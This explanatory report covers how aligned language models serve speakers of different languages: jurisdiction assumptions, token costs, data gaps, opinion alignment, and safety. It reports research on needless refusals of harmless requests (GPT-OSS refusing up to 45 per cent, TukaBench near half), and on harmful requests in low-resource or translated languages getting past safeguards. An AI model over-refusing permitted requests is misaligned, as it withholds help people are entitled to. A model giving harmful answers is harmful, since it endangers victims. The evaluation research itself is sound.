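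They wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance, taxes and protection from discrimination, each in English and Mandarin Chinese. Four American and three Chinese models answered each version under three sets of instructions. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 responses and recorded which country's rules each one relied on. A second annotator checked 150 of the responses and agreed with the first on 83 per cent.

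With no added instructions, the models assumed American rules in about 24 per cent of responses to English prompts and Chinese rules in about 51 per cent of responses to Chinese prompts. In the other responses, they usually compared several countries or kept to general principles. When Wang and Suresh told them to give only one answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5 per cent of responses to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3 per cent of responses to Chinese prompts. A company that instructs its assistant to give a single answer could therefore, without noticing, give English speakers outside the United States more answers that assume American rules. An instruction to answer directly and concisely made little difference, and the models assumed American rules in about 25 per cent of responses to English prompts.

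The assumption that people live where their language is mainly spoken is often right, since most people who write in Mandarin live in China. It is wrong for people whose language doesn't match their country, such as a Chinese student in Germany who asks about health insurance. English speakers in Nigeria, India and Canada face the same problem on a larger scale, because English is an official language in all three. Users may not notice the mistake if they don't know the local rules well, which may be why they asked.

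Wang and Suresh could not tell whether pre-training or alignment causes these assumptions, but the results for the Chinese models hint at pre-training. When these models had to give one answer to an English prompt, they assumed American rules 81 per cent of the time, more often than the American models did. Chinese companies probably did not train this behaviour deliberately. A more likely source is the text that all these models are pre-trained on, in which English terms like "income tax" mostly appear alongside American institutions.

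Alignment training could still reduce the problem, whatever its cause. A model can learn to ask where the user lives, or to start by saying which country its answer applies to. Wang and Suresh recommend both but warn that constant questions would be tiresome, especially for newcomers who don't yet know the official terms. The prompts were short phrases with no context, whereas a real user might mention a city or a visa, and an app might already have the user's location.

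### The price of an answer

Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and businesses that build services on a model usually pay for each token it reads or writes. Developers build the model's fixed list of tokens from sample text. If the sample is mostly English, a common English word is usually a single token, while a word in a less common language or script may take several. The same question and answer can therefore cost much more in that language or script.

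*Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an article from the United Nations Development Programme and the Korea AI Safety Institute, reports that using AI in other languages can cost up to five times as much as equivalent use in English. The answers are often worse as well, and the article calls this combination a "double tax".

As accuracy becomes more equal, price makes up more of this tax. Suppose an answer in another language costs five times as much as one in English, and a model is 87 per cent as accurate in that language as in English, as Haiku 5.5 is in Yoruba. Each correct answer then costs 5.7 times as much as in English. Raising relative accuracy to 98.5 per cent would lower this only to 5.1 times. A clinic that could afford 10,000 answers in English could afford only 2,000 in the other language.

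This difference in price comes from how developers choose to split text before pre-training, not from alignment training. People who pay a flat subscription, or nothing, may not notice it. It matters more to local companies, schools and clinics that want to build a service in their own language.

Using a smaller model saves money but reduces accuracy more for some users than for others. Moving from Fable 5.2 to Haiku 5.5 lowers the Spanish score from 99.8 to 98.1 per cent of the English score, and the Yoruba score from 98.5 to 87.0 per cent. A Yoruba speaker can also save money by writing in English, which avoids the extra tokens. However, they may get a worse answer if their English is weak, and they are more likely to get one that assumes American rules.

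### Data, income and connectivity

Much of the remaining inequality begins with the text available for pre-training. In the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), the economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler notes that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses. Languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries have too little text online, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers. Base models reflect this shortage before alignment, as they did in Chen and Jumelet's grammar tests.

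Income and internet access also influence which languages developers work on. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) collected data on 6,003 languages and counted the models for each on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained only about 30 per cent of the variation in the number of models. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers but only 10 models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million.

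Occhini and colleagues combined their other data into two scores for each language. One mostly reflects digital resources, such as the amount of web text and the number of active Wikipedia users. The other mostly reflects internet use, education and human development where the language is spoken. Each score predicted the number of models about equally well with the other held constant. These are correlations, but they suggest that more text alone would not close the gap for communities with low incomes and poor internet connections.

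The paper concludes that inequality between languages is growing, while Anthropic's results show shrinking gaps. Both can be true, because Occhini and colleagues count models and acknowledge that they don't measure quality. English gained up to 50,000 new models in a year, while some of the least-served languages gained about four. But a Yoruba speaker doesn't need a model made specially for Yoruba if a general one works almost as well in Yoruba as in English. The count is more informative about languages that leading developers don't test, and about places where people need a small model that can run without a good connection.

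People may also not use a model that is available to them. Occhini and colleagues estimate how many people speak a language that at least one ready-to-use conversational model covers, but this includes people with no internet access. To compare the benefit in two countries, researchers also need to know what share of people in each use an assistant. If the assistant is equally good in both countries and its users use it equally often, a country where 60 per cent of people use it gets four times as much help per person as one where 15 per cent do. Song and colleagues report that the language gap is slowing adoption in areas that matter for development, so poor quality in the past may keep use low even after the models improve.

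Companies that do alignment training choose which languages to include in the fine-tuning data, whether the model asks which country a user lives in, and how it responds to someone who writes in broken English. They can't put more Igbo text on the web or bring the internet to a village. However, Occhini and colleagues identify 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that appear to have the data and infrastructure to support more models and other language tools but have fewer than three.

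## Who is protected from harmful answers

A harmful answer may hurt the person who asks, such as someone thinking about self-harm, or someone else, such as the target of a fraud. Researchers have generally believed that safety training protects English speakers best. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites two findings behind this view. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach tested a widely used model with unsafe prompts, and its safeguards failed on under 1 per cent of them in English but on 79 per cent in low-resource languages. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when the user meant no harm.

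Small open models still refuse harmful requests less often in languages with little web text. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave three of these models the same harmful requests in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 per cent of the requests in ten languages with a lot of web text, including English, but only 43.9 per cent in six languages with very little, such as Yoruba and Khmer. In those six languages, Gemma 2 refused 70.3 per cent and Qwen2.5 refused 28.8 per cent. Some of the replies that were not refusals may have been too garbled to help anyone do harm.

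Commercial models are not always safer in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 model configurations, and 22 of the configurations gave harmful answers most often in English.

### What a failure rate leaves out

The usual measure of safety is the failure rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. Suppose a model's failure rate is 6 per cent in English and 10 per cent in Swahili. The model may be less safe in Swahili, but the gap could also come from badly translated prompts or from a judge that makes more mistakes when grading Swahili answers.

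In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two failure rates are comparable only if both accurately estimate the same thing. For example, a rate based on one answer per prompt is not comparable with a rate based on the worst of many answers. Their paper is mainly about comparing models and test methods, but the same problems arise when comparing languages.

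An imperfect judge changes the measured rate in a predictable way:

measured rate = (share of harmful answers the judge catches × true rate) + (share of safe answers the judge wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

In one of the paper's examples, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of each system's answers correctly. Yet the measured rate of harmful answers is 46 per cent for the first system and 60 per cent for the second. This happens if the judge catches 76 per cent of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 per cent of its safe ones, but catches 90 per cent of the second system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30 per cent of its safe ones.

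Wrongly flagged answers distort the measured failure rate even more when failures are rare. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 5 per cent in both English and Swahili, and the judge catches 90 per cent of harmful answers in both. If the judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of safe answers in English and 6 per cent in Swahili, the measured failure rates will be 6.4 and 10.2 per cent. The model would seem much less safe in Swahili, although the difference comes entirely from the judge's errors.

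Poorly chosen prompts can also make safety scores misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test whether models would break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering one prompt would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model would get a worse safety score for helpfully answering the two permitted questions.

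### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Zhang and colleagues treat each language model as a pupil and each harmful prompt as a question, and they count a safe response as a correct answer. They estimate the probability of a safe response as

P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

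Here j is the model, i the prompt and L the language. The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50 per cent, large positive numbers come close to 100 per cent, and large negative ones come close to zero. The other terms are:

- θ_j (theta) is the model's general level of safety.
- δ_jL (delta) is how much safer or less safe that model is in language L.
- β_i (beta) is how hard it is to respond safely to the prompt in English.
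- γ_L (gamma) is the extra difficulty of language L, which is the same for every prompt and model.
- τ_iL (tau) is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this particular language.
- α_i (alpha) is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

δ, γ and τ are all zero for English. The following example uses the invented values α = 1.5, β = −0.4 and, for Swahili, γ = 0.2.

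| Case | θ + δ | β + γ + τ | P(safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer model, English | 1.2 | −0.4 | 92% |
| Safer model, Swahili, no prompt-specific gap | 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 | −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2 | 84% |
| Safer model, Swahili, τ = 1 | 0.9 | −0.2 + 1.0 = 0.8 | 54% |
| Less safe model, English | −0.4 | −0.4 | 50% |
| Less safe model, Swahili, no prompt-specific gap | −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1 | −0.2 | 61% |

The first model is less safe in Swahili partly because Swahili is harder for every model and partly because of its own weakness in the language. On the prompt with a τ of 1, its chance of responding safely falls to just above 50%. The second model is safer in Swahili than in English because its δ of 0.5 outweighs the language's extra difficulty of 0.2. A single failure rate for Swahili would combine these effects.

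The term τ measures differential item functioning, where a question is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. For example, a maths problem about baseball may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game, even if they are just as good at maths. With safety prompts, the groups are the same models working in different languages, and a mistranslated word can make a prompt harder in one language even if the models are just as safe in that language.

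γ and τ are hard to tell apart. If models do worse in Swahili on every prompt, either Swahili is harder in general (γ) or each prompt has its own problem in Swahili (τ). Test designers address this with anchor questions, which they assume have no such problem in any language. Zhang and colleagues excluded prompts that models nearly always or almost never handled safely, then chose as anchors the 40 remaining prompts that behaved most similarly in English and the other languages. They kept τ close to zero for the anchors and let it differ from zero for other prompts only where the data supported it.

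This method can choose faulty anchors. Zhang and colleagues tested it on simulated data in which half the prompts had a language problem. When every problem made the prompt harder, 60 per cent of the chosen anchors were faulty, which is worse than choosing at random. When the problems made some prompts harder and others easier, in a mix like the one they found in the real data, 27 per cent were faulty. The estimates of τ are therefore more useful for finding prompts to inspect than for exact measurement.

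### When English is the least safe language

The prompts came from MultiJail, a collection of 315 harmful requests written in English and translated into nine other languages, including Chinese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. The 61 configurations came from running 16 models from five companies, each at up to four settings that control how much its answers vary. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, and GPT-5.2 graded the answers.

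| Family | Configurations | Least safe in English | Harmful answers, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 16 | 16 | 5.3–28.1% |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 4 | 2.9–3.0% |
| Claude | 5 | 2 | 2.3–4.4% |
| GPT | 12 | 0 | 4.2–6.6% |
| Gemini | 24 | 0 | 3.5–11.8% |

GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the older research would predict. The Grok models together gave harmful answers more often in English (22.0 per cent of prompts) than in Bengali (12.3 per cent). For the versions that don't reason before answering, the rates were 35.4 and 18.8 per cent. The model people use can matter more than the language they write in. Bengali speakers who use the non-reasoning Grok models are better protected than English speakers who do, but much worse protected than DeepSeek's users, who got harmful answers to about 3 per cent of prompts on average across all languages.

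Results from four settings of the same model are not independent. When Zhang and colleagues kept only one setting per model, 6 of the 16 models were least safe in English, including all four Grok models. If all ten languages were equally safe, English would come last for one or two of the 16 by chance. Six is clearly more, but models from the same company tend to behave alike, so this is weaker evidence than six independent models would provide.

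On a second set of prompts, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, the same number as on the first set, but eight of the Grok configurations no longer showed the pattern and eight GPT configurations now did. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be specific to one test, and it is harder to attribute to any one company's approach to safety training, which is one of the explanations Zhang and colleagues suggest. They did not test what causes it.

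Some open models behave this way too. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight open models on harmful requests in up to 60 languages. Llama 3.3 answered 13.0 per cent of the original English requests and an average of 5.3 per cent of the translated ones. Olmo 3.1 answered none of the English requests but 13.7 per cent of the translated ones, so testing it only in English would not have revealed the problem. Gemma 4 did worse in English on one set of requests and better on another. The translated versions also varied the wording, so language may not explain the whole difference. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that AfriqueQwen, a model for African languages, followed harmful instructions most noticeably in English.

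Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages. When Zhang and colleagues gave a model the same prompt ten times, it was more likely to give both safe and harmful answers in Javanese, Bengali or Swahili, and least likely to in English. Two Swahili speakers who ask the same question may therefore get different levels of protection. A test that collects only one answer per prompt is also less reliable in these languages.

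Prompt-specific gaps were also more common in Javanese and Swahili. Excluding the anchors, 44 per cent of prompts in Javanese and 34 per cent in Swahili were harder than the language's general difficulty would predict, compared with 17 to 27 per cent in the other seven languages. The largest gaps tended to involve physical subjects such as theft and weapons, while prompts about discrimination had smaller gaps.

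### Mistranslation, culture and incomprehension

Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated the translations of all 315 prompts into their languages. Of these 945 translations, 40 were poor or unintelligible and another 66 had noticeable faults, together 11 per cent of a collection whose makers describe it as natively translated. In Bengali, a request for help hot-wiring a car had become a request for help warming one up. Models' answers to it counted as unsafe 57 per cent of the time, although advice on warming up a car is harmless. In another prompt, "drugs" had become "medicine".

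Even so, automatic measures of translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in τ (a correlation of about −0.10). This probably understates the effect of translation quality, because the automatic measures agreed only weakly with the native speakers, especially in Chinese. However, the native speakers' ratings had an even weaker correlation with τ, at −0.01. Bad translations seem to create a few very large gaps and have little effect on the rest. Severe mistranslations produced six of the 50 largest gaps, compared with about two expected by chance.

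Cultural differences may explain some of the others. Native speakers looked at 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme values of τ, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One was a request for somebody's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. Another named an American financier whom few Thai speakers would recognise as a real person with a right to privacy. Thirty prompts are too few to show how common such mismatches are.

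Some of the prompts weren't harmful in any language. One asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or open to a harmless reading. If a model answers these in English but refuses them in Bengali, it will look safer in Bengali when it is really less helpful.

A model can also seem safe because it doesn't understand the question. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) raises this possibility for any language with a lower safety failure rate than English. Zhang and colleagues tested for this in Grok by having another model label each reply as genuine or as a misunderstanding. About 2 per cent of replies in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali were misunderstandings. After they removed these, the safety failure rate was still 6 to 10 percentage points higher in English than in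 those three languages.

Obvious incomprehension therefore doesn't explain the Grok result. The check caught irrelevant replies and replies stating that the model couldn't read the language. But it would count a reply as genuine if the model had missed the harmful part of the request and answered something innocent instead. Apart from Grok, Zhang and colleagues report incomprehension rates only for one GPT model, which almost never failed to understand. They therefore did not rule out incomprehension in the DeepSeek and Claude configurations that did worst in English.

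The analysis uses English as the reference language, so β describes each prompt in English and every other language is measured by its distance from English. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other nine languages as the reference. English was still the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations, and the models' safety rankings stayed much the same. The list of problem prompts changed more. The lists of the 100 largest gaps under two different reference languages shared about 55 entries on average.

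Whichever reference is used, both test sets began in English and reflect what English speakers thought of as harmful, so neither shows how well a model handles dangers that people in Kenya or Bangladesh would consider more pressing. Neuwinger and colleagues adapted some requests to local groups, events and institutions. Most models answered fewer of these than of the plain translations, but one version of Apertus, a Swiss open model, answered more (12.2 per cent against 10.1). The adaptations used automatically generated descriptions of each culture, so they are only a partial substitute for prompts that local people write.

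The study by Zhang and colleagues has other limits. Most of its 16 models are the cheaper, faster ones in each company's range, and newer models have since replaced many of them. Sixteen is also a small sample for a statistical model with this many terms. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), which applies the same theory to maths and general knowledge questions, uses more than 100 models. People checked GPT-5.2's grades on only 30 responses per language and relied on Google Translate for most languages. They agreed with it more closely in English than in Bengali, Javanese or Chinese, and such unequal judge error can distort a comparison.

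The study also cannot show how much alignment training contributed to the gaps, because it did not test base models. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Shen and colleagues that such training often produced larger improvements in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones. If so, the training widened the safety gap without necessarily making anyone less safe.

### Tests by government institutes

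*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. National AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain and the European Union translated over 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and copyright, and had people who knew each language read the answers. They counted an answer as acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm.

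On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. On privacy prompts, however, English scored about 8 per cent below the best other language for one model and about 14 per cent below for the other. Comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates the difference, but this is another case where English speakers did not get the most protection.

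The results can also depend heavily on the judge. A model judge disagreed with the human readers on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers, 15.0 per cent of Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of Mandarin ones. These disagreements are as large as the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to measure. Most often, the judge accepted an answer because it began with a warning, even though it then gave harmful information. The institutes used two model judges instead of one in a later exercise on AI agents, which carry out tasks for users (*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026).

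Human readers noticed problems that a single score would not show. When asked in Telugu about a man in Yokohama, one model replied partly in English with facts about the actress Reese Witherspoon. The answer disclosed no private information, but it is hard to call it safe. One copyright prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The reader who assessed the Cantonese answers was judging them for people from Hong Kong living in Canada, so the request was harmless for that audience.

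Canada's institute compared 496 pairs of English and Farsi (Iranian Persian) answers and found 21 in which only the English answer was acceptable. When a user asked about a neighbour making unlicensed guns, the English answer advised avoiding the neighbour and reporting the matter, while the Farsi one suggested talking to the neighbour. Some other Farsi answers were acceptable but weaker than their English counterparts. The English reply to a question about denying girls an education strongly condemned the idea, while the Farsi reply said that girls could benefit from education and disagreed only mildly. Only one person assessed the Farsi answers, and the two models date from 2024, so these examples are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

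### Persian answers about antisemitism

More recent assistants have shown a similar difference. In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questions in English and Persian. All four assistants identified and rejected antisemitism less readily in Persian than in English (*Lost in Translation: How AI Chatbots Fail Persian Speakers on Antisemitism*, 2026).

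One question was whether recent American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike". Gemini called the word an antisemitic trope when answering in English, but rarely did so in Persian, where it mostly discussed national interests and strategy. In Persian, the word is an ordinary, though insulting, adjective. ADL suggests that models learn this usage from Persian text, which contains less discussion of antisemitism than English text. Such answers mainly leave Jews unprotected, whatever language they speak, rather than the Persian speakers who asked.

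Persian speakers were more directly disadvantaged in the facts they received. ADL found nearly 300 links to sources in ChatGPT's English answers and none in its Persian ones. When asked whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war, Gemini mentioned American casualties in English, but in Persian it discussed what might happen if a war began, even though one was already under way. These differences are the most convincing part of the comparison because they don't depend on how antisemitism is defined.

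The rest is harder to weigh, partly because ADL reports examples and themes rather than rates. ADL says it used a Western framework to identify antisemitism. Its researchers read the Persian answers in machine translation, and a native speaker checked 20 of them. The report also counts 800 answers, although the method it describes (four assistants, each asked eight questions ten times in two languages) would produce 640. The examples still show a difference between the languages that refusal tests would miss, because the assistants answered in both.

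### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused everything would never give a harmful answer, so a low failure rate means little unless the model also answers harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues tested both with pairs of requests that have nearly the same wording but differ in the detail that makes one of them harmful. These are averages across languages for five of their models:

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
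|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Qwen and GPT-OSS are equally safe by the first measure, but GPT-OSS refuses nine times as many harmless requests. The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates. Fluent speakers who checked a sample of the requests agreed with 91 per cent of the "harmful" labels but only 65 per cent of the "harmless" ones, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable. On a second set of requests, the share of harmless requests refused rose to 17.0 per cent for Qwen and 45.1 per cent for GPT-OSS. Neuwinger and colleagues also found that training on their multilingual data could reduce both harmful answers and needless refusals.

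Error-rate parity covers both harmful answers and needless refusals, but there is less evidence on how needless refusals differ between languages. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on about 400 medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English or German, about six in Swahili (1.5 per cent) and about eight in Zulu (2.0 per cent). The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 per cent of questions overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Refusals of medical questions seem to have become a minor problem in leading models, though a model that answers every question in Zulu may still answer some badly.

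Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects, although it handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. A low average refusal rate could still hide a higher one in a language that makes up a small part of the test.

Refusals are more common in some tests of other languages. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of South Asian languages, models refused 4 to 9 per cent of harmless prompts. Across all its prompts, harmful and harmless, refusals and unclear answers were unusually common in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi, while Hindi and Marathi had more safe answers. *TukaBench* (2026), which covers English and African languages, reports that models often refused close to half of its harmless prompts. The languages differed more clearly in how often answers were incoherent or missed the point, which happened more in the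 African languages. Such an answer is no better than a refusal for someone who needs help, but a test that counted only refusals would score it as a success.

People who write in the same language can also get both needless refusals and harmful answers. In the institutes' exercise, one of the models was more cautious about copyright in Farsi than in English and often refused harmless questions. Yet one Farsi answer to a request for secret information from a defence ministry began with a refusal and then recommended a messaging app for sharing such information.

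## Whose opinions and values aligned models match

A model can answer people's questions well and protect them from harm, yet express views that most people in their country reject. In open models from 2023, alignment training moved survey answers towards American opinion, relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. The answers of newer commercial models match the opinions of Swedes more closely than those of Bulgarians, and the opinions of well-off Europeans more closely than those of poor ones. These gaps are harder to interpret than gaps in accuracy, because small changes to a question can alter a model's answer and it's unclear whether people benefit from a model whose answers match the average opinion in their country.

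### How researchers score agreement

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard method in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave to each answer with the share of people in each country who had chosen it.

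The usual comparison is based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. If P stands for the model's shares, Q for the country's and M for the average of the two, then

divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

Similarity is 1 minus the divergence, averaged over all the questions. For example, a model might give 60 per cent to the first of two possible answers and 40 per cent to the second. In a country where people split 70/30, M, the average of the two distributions, is 65/35. The two sums are 0.0078 and 0.0081, so the divergence, which is their average, is about 0.008 and the similarity is 0.99. In a country that splits 30/70, the similarity is 0.93.

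| Model's answers | Similarity to the 70/30 country | Similarity to the 30/70 country |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 50/50 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 100/0 | 0.83 | 0.51 |

The two countries have opposite majorities, but the 60/40 model's scores for them differ by only 0.06. A model that answers by coin toss scores 0.97 with both. A model that always gives the first country's majority answer scores 0.83 there, less than the 60/40 model scores in the country it mostly disagrees with. A high score therefore means that a model's answers vary as a population's do, which is different from agreeing with most of the people in it.

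Studies also use different versions of the measure. Durmus and colleagues describe theirs as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence. On that version, the 60/40 model would score 0.91 and 0.74, a gap of 17 points instead of 6.

### A shift towards American opinion

Ryan and colleagues used the divergence to compare models before and after alignment. They took the country with the most survey data in each of seven regions and kept the 245 questions that people in all seven countries had answered. Then they calculated how much more similar each model was to the United States than to each of the other countries. These are the results for Llama 2 and its aligned version, Llama 2 Chat, in percentage points:

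| Compared with | American lead before | American lead after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 | +4.2 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 | +1.7 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 | +6.0 |

The other aligned models showed similar trends. The American lead over Germany and Australia did not change significantly.

Some of this shift may come from more confident answers rather than different opinions. Durmus and colleagues note that models trained with human feedback tend to concentrate their probability on fewer answers than base models do. In the invented example, a model that moved from 60/40 to 100/0 would still favour the same answer, but the difference between its scores for the two countries would grow from 6 points to 32. But greater confidence can't easily explain the result for Nigeria, where the lead reversed.

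Some evidence also goes against the idea that alignment causes the shift. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tested one of the company's models, whose human feedback came mostly from North American raters. By default, the model's answers were most similar to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. But when they varied the amount of training with human feedback, they were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. Both results could be right if most of the shift happens when a base model first becomes an assistant and further training adds little.

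### Fluency in a language and the views of its speakers

A model that writes a language well doesn't necessarily express the opinions of the people who speak it. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model their questions in Russian, its answers were still closer to American and Canadian opinion than to Russian opinion.

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this with three Gemma models from Google and three OpenAI models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying a few random people on a topic, not to give its own opinion. They then compared the share of imaginary people in favour with the share of real people in favour.

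Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills matched local opinion better in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was clearly true only in English, and in Dutch the more capable models did worse. With three models in each family, these trends are tentative. In Dutch, five of the six models matched American opinion better than Dutch opinion. In Danish, three matched American opinion better than Danish opinion, and in Portuguese, none matched American opinion better than local opinion.

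The consistency of a model's answers predicted its cultural fit better than its language skills did, partly because answers that vary at random can't correlate strongly with anything. The models resembled these populations much less than the populations resembled one another. The highest correlation between a model and a population was about 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the study correlated at between 0.7 and 0.95.

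Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, report a similar result for moral and civic questions. Their model's answers changed with the language, but the changes did not reproduce the moral differences between countries.

The developer's country may matter too. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He et al., 2026) found that Western models consistently prioritized values like autonomy, while Chinese models prioritized values like harmony. The paper attributes this to both pre-training and human feedback, but comparing finished models can't show how much each contributed. A Chinese developer also doesn't guarantee a Chinese outlook in every respect. When required to give one answer to an English prompt, the Chinese models in Wang and Suresh's study assumed American rules even more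 often than the American models did.

### Differences within countries

Most of these studies compare a model with national averages. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) instead compared ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey from 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each model 47 of the survey's questions 20 times, used its most common answer to each, and dropped eight questions that some models would not answer.

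Each person's score with a model depends on how far apart their answers are. On a five-point scale, an identical answer scores 1 and each step away costs 0.2. These are some of the gaps between groups, averaged over the ten models:

| Better-matched group | Worse-matched group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants | Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
| People most comfortable with their income | People least comfortable with it | 0.039 |
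| Women | Men | 0.010 |

The largest of these gaps is a little under half a point on a five-point question. The models also matched highly educated people better than people with little education. But they matched people on farms and in the countryside better than people in big cities, so the idea that urban professionals build models that agree with them does not fully explain the pattern.

The differences between countries hardly changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the data to give every country roughly the same mix of people. This suggests that Swedes didn't score higher just because more of them are well educated or comfortably off. Country alone explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. Adding 15 personal characteristics raised this to between 28 and 43 per cent, which still left more than half of the variation unexplained.

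The results also depend on which questions are used. The survey includes 21 questions about personal values, which ask people how much they resemble someone described in a sentence or two. For most of the models, country explained much less of the variation on these questions than on the full set. The full set also covers subjects like gay rights, on which most models either supported equality or refused to answer. Wightman and colleagues think these responses may account for some of the gaps, including those between religious groups.

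A model's overall score is weak evidence of whose opinions it matches, because a model can score well by choosing the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. If people were spread evenly over five options, a model that always chose the middle would score 0.76, and one that always chose an end would score 0.60. The two models with the highest overall scores, Claude Opus 4.7 (0.75) and Mistral Large (0.71), both tended to choose the middle.

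### Values in advice and real conversations

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 with survey questions and with requests for advice, which are more common in everyday use. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, a written set of principles that draws on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Pourdavood chose 55 World Values Survey questions, mainly ones on which countries disagree strongly. Claude's answers were most similar to those of Germany, followed by the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States ranked 14th.

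On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position lay outside the range of the 90 national averages. For example, it rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability, while the highest national average was 9.02. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a national average combines people who disagree and so almost never reaches the end of a scale. Any Dane or Dutch person who answers 10 is also outside the range. Many people share Claude's answers, although those answers vary less than a population's.

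Pourdavood then rewrote each question as a request for advice, such as one from a parent whose son had just come out as gay. Adding a sentence saying which of 12 countries the user was writing from changed the position behind the advice in only a quarter of the comparisons. There was no significant overall shift for any country. Claude wrote one reply for each request and country, so the experiment could have missed small changes. A Claude model also judged the replies, although a person who checked 40 of them agreed with it closely.

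The language of a conversation seems to make more difference, at least to tone. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) covers 309,815 real conversations in 20 languages, all on subjective tasks such as advice and feedback. It builds on *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which identified 3,307 values in Claude's replies. The newer study grouped these into 339 and looked for values that tended to occur together. One resulting scale runs from warmth, which includes encouragement, to rigour, which includes accuracy.

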